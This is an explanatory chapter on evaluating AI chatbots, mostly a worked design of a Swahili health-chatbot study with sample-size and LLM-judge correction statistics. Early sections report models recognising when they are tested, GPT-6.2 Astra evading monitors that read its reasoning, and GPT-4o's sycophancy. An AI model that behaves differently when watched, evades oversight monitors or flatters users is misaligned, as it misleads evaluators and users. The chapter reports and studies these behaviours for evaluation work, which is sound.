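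Daily testing can also reveal that the product has changed. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an audit during which Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, from about 2 February 2026 and especially for questions about elections. When the auditors asked Google's AI why, its answer was that the change was meant to improve accuracy and make AI search easier to monetise. A chatbot's explanation is weak evidence about its owner's decisions, but the recorded answers clearly show the change.

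Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argues that auditors should keep such records continuously, across many topics, companies and languages. Chatbots change often and can give different people different answers, and researchers usually can't recover what a chatbot told people in the past. To find out next year whether bad answers had lowered turnout in a county, researchers would need a record begun before the election. Engler acknowledges that continuous monitoring is expensive and complicated. It also collects answers to the auditors' questions rather than to voters' own.

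Audits can lead to fixes. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. The researchers could learn much less about other chatbots, because the chatbots' owners gave them little access to data.

### When models recognise tests

A developer can repeat its own tests more easily than an outsider can, but newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, referred to being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

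Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of some kind of task but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them, a fifth of the true rate. Evaluators could try to discard the tests that the model recognised, but Astra may recognise many without mentioning it, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did. A few days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

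The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November and quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This doesn't prove that the model behaves worse elsewhere, because a model might recognise a test and still act as it otherwise would. But evaluators can no longer assume this, so a good score is weaker evidence than it once was of how a model behaves outside tests.

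Real users do not write their requests as tests, so a model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Misbehaviour in real use is also what evaluators were trying to predict, so they can observe it without extrapolating. Developers can get some of this benefit before a release by imitating real work. The card for GPT-6 Astra describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the requests that OpenAI's staff send to Codex, the company's coding agent. Such a simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles later use, and evaluators can learn little about what a grieving teenager might ask from the requests of programmers at an AI company.

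In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than earlier models at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a developer that relies on such a monitor could also miss misbehaviour after release. User complaints and damaged files don't depend on the monitor, but they come later.

### The price of learning from real use

Developers who rely on observation after release find a fault only after users have been exposed to it. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for about three days, and OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old model could not undo any quarrel or rash decision that the flattery had encouraged. The flattery was obvious enough to provoke a public backlash, but a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months.

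It is harder to find the cause of a fault than to find the fault itself. OpenAI suspected that each of several changes had contributed to the sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse for some users, but a week after the launch its assessment was still preliminary. To separate the causes, a developer would have to compare versions of the model that each leave out one change. It would preferably do this on stored prompts, since it would be hard to justify giving real users a version it expects to be harmful. Outsiders face even more uncertainty. If complaints about a chatbot double in a week, the model may have changed, or news coverage may have prompted more people to complain.

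The best evidence of how released systems behave is in their conversation logs, which companies keep private because people discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages in them. But this privacy also lets a company decide which faults the public hears about. OpenAI published a frank account of its mistake in 2025, but nobody outside the company can check how many conversations went wrong. Companies could give independent researchers supervised access to a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it. People who discuss their most private troubles are probably the least likely to agree, so the sample would underrepresent them.

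## Designing a human evaluation and combining it with automatic scores

Suppose a company has a health chatbot that works well in English and plans to launch it in Tanzania, where most users would write in Swahili. The model does well on medical exam questions, and an LLM judge passes 90% of its Swahili answers. The company could learn from conversation logs how well the chatbot serves Tanzanians, but only after some users had acted on bad advice. It therefore wants people to test the chatbot before the launch.

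### What to measure

"Good advice" could mean advice that is correct, that people understand or that they like. The company wants people who consult the chatbot to choose a safe course of action that they can carry out, so it chooses a construct closer to that aim. Telling a patient to go to a hospital might be right in London but useless in a Tanzanian village where the nearest one is a day's journey away.

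To measure this, the researchers adapt the Oxford experiment, in which people consulted a chatbot about an imagined illness and then chose what to do. A panel of Tanzanian doctors and nurses decides in advance which choice or choices count as a success for each scenario.

People's choices are a better main measure than their ratings, because people can prefer what serves them worse. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they were much faster and made fewer errors with a single-level one. The company still collects ratings, since people may stop using a chatbot they dislike.

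As in the Oxford study, the researchers randomly assign some participants, here half, to a control group, who use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or a call to a relative. Having everyone work both with and without the chatbot would require fewer people, but anyone who had already discussed a scenario with the chatbot would remember its advice.

### Participants, tasks and questions

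The participants should resemble the future users. The company recruits in Swahili, in towns and villages, and includes parents of small children and people who have never used a chatbot. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, recommend asking about such experience beforehand. Their guidelines draw on four of their own studies, two on voice assistants in cars and two on image tools for designers. In one of the car studies, they had not screened participants, who used the commands they knew from assistants at home. This made it hard to tell whether a problem came from unfamiliarity or from a fault in the system.

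Park and colleagues also recommend a warm-up that resembles the real task, followed by time to experiment without pressure. They advise against introducing a system as "AI-powered", because participants then tend to use it as they would a familiar AI product. That advice suits a study of new ways to give a car instructions, but suits a health chatbot less well. Real users will know they are talking to an AI system, and this may affect how far they trust it, so the company should introduce the chatbot in the words it will use at launch.

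Local nurses write 60 scenarios, and each participant gets five at random. If the whole study used only five scenarios, one unusual case could decide the result. The researchers play each scenario as a recorded story, so participants have to describe the symptoms in their own words rather than copy a doctor's summary into the chat.

Question wording can influence the answers. "How helpful was the chatbot?" implies that it helped. The researchers ask "What would you do now?", and then "What, if anything, was unclear or seemed wrong?" They leave the rating scales until last, because a scale labelled "trust" would suggest something to complain about. Park and colleagues also suggest asking participants what they expected to happen, which can reveal misunderstandings that nobody mentioned during the task.

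Even simple questions need a trial run. Elangovan and colleagues give the example "Is there a dog in this image?", which leaves a rater unsure whether a toy dog or a wolf counts. They suggest having some raters look for ambiguous cases, adding those cases to the instructions as examples, and only then starting the real rating.

### Choosing a rating scale

Tanzanian clinicians also grade the chatbot's answers directly, and their grading method could affect the result. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people evaluate the same eight texts, two from each of four models. Five people gave scores from 1 to 5, five answered yes or no to statements about quality, five chose between pairs of texts, and five picked the best and worst of four. GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral last with every method, but the order of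 the two models in between varied by method.

With five people per method, that change could easily be due to chance. The difference in effort is clearer, since choosing between pairs took an average of 61 minutes and scoring took 26. Popp and colleagues estimate that a properly sized comparison of the four models would cost about €3,700 with pairs and €170 with scores, though with so few participants these estimates are rough. Nearly half of the participants also had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", even when given a definition.

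The company therefore avoids broad terms. Its clinicians answer specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about danger signs, and then pass or fail the whole answer. In a pilot, they also score 50 answers from 1 to 5. If a different version of the chatbot does better under each method, the company should report both results rather than choose one afterwards.

### How many people to recruit

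The company expects about 50% of choices to succeed in the control group and wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of answers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, the result is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 answers per group.

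This formula assumes that the answers are independent, but each participant gives five. A careful person will tend to do well on all of them, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the number of answers by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. They then need 693 answers per group, or 139 people per group and 278 in all. If they ignored the correlation and recruited 77 people per group, their chance of detecting the improvement would be only about 55%.

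Ten scenarios per person would reduce the number of people needed to 108 per group, but the sessions would take twice as long, and tired participants might answer carelessly. Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten would require about four times as many people.

The researchers also decide in advance when to stop. If they tested for a difference after each fifth of the data and stopped at the first significant result, the risk of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%, so they analyse the main result once, after the last participant. Under a separate safety rule, they can pause at any time if two clinicians judge a piece of advice dangerous, and staff correct any bad advice before a participant goes home. The company also sets its conditions for launch: users must do better than the control group, and the data must be compatible with a true pass rate of at least 85% for the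 chatbot's answers.

In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a card for recording decisions like these. The company could answer the card's five questions as follows.

| Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| What are we evaluating? | The whole product in Swahili, by whether users choose a safe and practicable course of action |
| How? | A randomised comparison, interviews, and pass-or-fail grades for the chatbot's answers |
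| Who takes part? | 278 members of the public, Tanzanian clinicians and an LLM judge |
| When, and for how long? | One session each before launch, then a three-month pilot in two regions |
| How do we check the evaluation? | Random order, repeated ratings, agreement between clinicians, and a comparison of the judge with the clinicians |

Ma and colleagues used the card to review 39 systems built on language models. Only five of the studies had more than 30 participants, and only two observed people using the system in everyday life. Of 25 studies that measured effects on users numerically, eight relied entirely on users' own ratings. There is little evidence that the card improves evaluations, since its designers tried it with only two researchers and two doctoral students. They also acknowledge that busy teams may fill it in as a formality. Still, the last two questions are easy to forget,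 and both researchers who tried it said they would consider adding a longer study in real use.

### Biases in the ratings

Raters who compare two answers may favour whichever they read first. Suppose they prefer the new version of a chatbot 60% of the time when its answer comes first and 44% when it comes second. If the new version always came first, it would seem clearly better, but the average across both orders is 52%, which is close to a tie. The remedy is to randomise the order of the answers in each comparison, along with the order of the scenarios.

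People are more inclined to believe a statement when the writing is fluent. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 300 laypeople rated answers from doctors and an early language model to questions that patients had asked doctors online. Participants rated the model answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write them at least as fluently.

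Specialists can make the same error when rushed. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and checking each one. For advice about a feverish child, a clinician would check the dose, the interval between doses and the signs that the child needs hospital care, each against a reference. Checking each fact takes longer than giving one score for accuracy, which may be why nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales for factual correctness or completeness.

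In one cited study, 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again a short time later. Middling ratings are the least stable. To measure this inconsistency, the researchers can slip 20 earlier answers into a clinician's later batches. They can then simplify any question on which the verdicts keep changing.

A participant may paste the question into a chatbot and submit its reply. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and looked for signs of this, such as long pasted answers. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on the recruitment site Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found no suspected cases among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste worked less well, because data quality on Mechanical Turk fell. These figures are estimates, since they could not confirm who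 had used AI.

AI-assisted responses are also getting harder to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent, although the agents left traces in their behaviour. The surest remedy is to hold at least some sessions in person, at clinics and community centres. If online and in-person participants give very different answers, the researchers should investigate before combining the two sets.

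### Outputs that vary between runs

A generative model can give different answers to the same question, so two participants with the same scenario may in effect test different products. Popp and colleagues chose one good and one bad text from 20 attempts by each model. GPT-4's good text generally ranked below the other models' good texts, but its bad text was much better than their bad ones. An evaluator who saw only a good output from each model would have ranked GPT-4 too low.

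The company should use the same version of the chatbot throughout the study and record every prompt, answer and delay. Park and colleagues also label events such as invented facts or a delay of more than three seconds. In one of their studies, they separated the sessions with invented facts from the others and could then tell which poor usability scores were due to the model and which to the interface design.

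They also recommend preparing answers in case the system fails, so that a breakdown does not ruin the session. This makes sense for testing a new button, but in a safety test, replacing a failed answer would hide what the company needs to know. The researchers can let the participant continue, but they should count the failure.

For an average score, a thousand different questions are more informative than one question asked a thousand times, but questions about dangerous situations also need to be repeated. One such situation is degedege, a Swahili name for an illness of small children with fever and convulsions, which is often severe malaria. If the chatbot advises taking the child to hospital in all of 60 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

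### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers, more than clinicians can read. The company collects 10,000 questions from callers to a health line who have agreed to share them, and the judge passes 90% of the chatbot's answers. The margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points because the sample is so large, but this margin covers only chance variation, not the judge's mistakes.

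To estimate those, the company draws another 200 questions at random from the same source. The judge and the clinicians grade these answers independently.

| | Clinicians pass | Clinicians fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 158 | 24 | 182 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge passes 91% of this sample and the clinicians pass 80%, so the judge is too lenient by 11 points. Subtracting this from its score on the large set gives the corrected rate:

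90% − (91% − 80%) = 79%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it for machine-learning predictions in general, in a 2023 paper of the same name. It makes no assumptions about how the judge works or why it errs, but the 200 answers must be a random sample. If the clinicians checked only answers that users had complained about, the judge would probably look more lenient than it is.

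The company could also ignore the judge and report the clinicians' 80%. The advantage of combining the two is precision. The clinicians' figure has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which is the sum of two parts:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + s²/m

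Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n = 10,000 answers, and s² is the variance of the difference between judge and clinicians on the m = 200 answers both rated. The difference is +1 for 24 answers, −1 for two and 0 for the rest, so s² is 26/200 − 0.11², or about 0.118. The standard error is then √(0.09/10,000 + 0.118/200), or just under 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval narrows from 74.5–85.5% with the clinicians' ratings alone to about 74–84% when the judge's scores are added. This small change affects the launch decision because only the narrower interval excludes the required 85%. The chatbot would have passed easily on the judge's uncorrected score of 90%.

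The gain depends on whether the judge can distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the judge passed every answer in both the large set and the sample, the corrected rate would be 100% − (100% − 80%), or 80%. The difference between judge and clinicians would be +1 for the 40 answers the clinicians failed and 0 for the other 160, so s² would be 0.2 − 0.2², or 0.16. The rate and standard error would both be the same as those from the clinicians' ratings alone. The Rwandan study's judges gave nearly every answer full marks for lack of demographic bias, so those scores would also have added little or nothing.

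A judge that passed 90% of answers at random would do harm, raising the standard error to about 3.5 points. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts do little to predict people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this version and gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

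effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

N is the total number of answers, and ρ² is the squared correlation between judge and clinicians. In the example, ρ² is about 0.29, so the 200 human labels are equivalent to about 280, and the judge's 10,000 verdicts save the clinicians from labelling about 80 more answers. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge if it is below 0.2. The company's judge falls between these thresholds, mainly because it caught only 16 of the 40 bad answers.

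Arawjo warns that adjusting the judge's instructions until it agrees with the clinicians on those 200 answers would make the sample understate the judge's errors. The company should adjust the judge on different answers and then draw a new sample.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then use its scores without correction. Arawjo shows how this can fail when comparing two versions of a system. In an example with simulated data, a student tests whether instructions to write plainly improve a chatbot's feedback on job interviews. The judge's scores show no real difference between the versions (−0.08 points out of 25), and their agreement with human scores is high (0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the judge gives longer answers higher scores, and plain answers are shorter. After correction with 15 human-scored items per version,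 the plain version leads by 1.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 2.32).

The opposite error, finding a difference that does not exist, can also occur. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, this risk was greatest when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9 on most measures, probably because even a small bias looks significant when a judge has little random error. The company therefore needs human labels for each version it compares. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per version, although a sample that small leaves wide margins of error.

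The correction also can't remove errors that the clinicians make. If they mistake fluency for accuracy, the corrected score will contain the same error. They might also secretly ask an LLM for their verdicts. If 30% of the clinicians' verdicts were copies of the judge's, the gap between them would shrink from 11 points to about 7.7, and the corrected rate would rise to 82% even though the chatbot had not improved.

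### Turning a remark into test items

The company also interviews 20 of the participants. If a fault would bother one user in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will mention it. For a fault that affects one user in a hundred, the chance is only 18%, so interviews in which nobody mentions a problem are weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. Spoken interviews are still worth the trouble, because Popp and colleagues' participants often wrote in the comment boxes only after a reminder but explained a good deal when somebody asked them.

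Suppose a mother says of a chatbot, "It told me to take him to hospital tonight, but there is no bus until morning." The researchers read the conversation to see what the chatbot knew. They find that it never asked how she would travel or told her what to do in the meantime. They then write 40 new questions that vary the illness, the distance, the time of day and the cost of the journey. Each question has specific criteria, such as "Does the answer say how to care for the child on the way?"

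Some of the questions should be controls. If a child is having convulsions and the hospital is nearby, the chatbot should send the family there immediately instead of asking about transport first. Without such questions, a developer could raise the score by making the chatbot ask everybody about transport.

The mother and a local nurse check that the new items capture the problem, and the company keeps the mother's original words with the items. A later evaluator can then see what the criteria were for and change them if the chatbot can satisfy them without helping. The company also withholds half of the items from the developers so they can't tune the chatbot to the whole set.

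If the chatbot fails 30 of the 40 new items, the company has a problem that its judge's original rubric did not cover. Other remarks, such as a complaint that the chatbot talks like a foreign official, are hard to turn into yes-or-no criteria. The company could ask Tanzanians to rate the tone of a sample of answers, or train a model on such ratings, as the disability organisations did with their Community Scorers.

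### When a warning should delay the release

A test with 40 items takes a few days, but the company may hear a worrying remark the evening before the launch. For example, a nurse might say the chatbot seemed too calm about degedege, even though every score looks good.

The scores are a reason to dismiss the warning only if the tests could have detected the fault. An evaluator can check this quickly by searching the test questions for the word. If it never appears, a high score is not evidence against the nurse's concern. For the same reason, OpenAI's good scores in April 2025 were not grounds for dismissing its testers' unease.

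The harm a failure could cause matters as much as its probability. Fixing a clumsy greeting can wait for the next update, even if ten people complain about it. A child with untreated severe malaria may die within days, so one credible warning justifies holding the launch until somebody has repeated the question a few dozen times and shown the answers to a doctor. If the chatbot fails once or twice, the company should delay the launch and fix the problem. If it passes every time, the company can proceed with a smaller pilot but should keep testing the question, since the failure rate could still be several per cent after 60 good answers.

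If the chatbot helps people choose better care, each week of delay also leaves some of them worse off. That is a good reason to check warnings quickly but a weak reason to ignore them, because a day spent on 60 repetitions is a small loss compared with a launch that the company has to reverse.

The company should decide before testing begins who can stop the launch, and that person should not be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. Anyone who overrules a warning should write down why, so the company can later compare those reasons with what happened.
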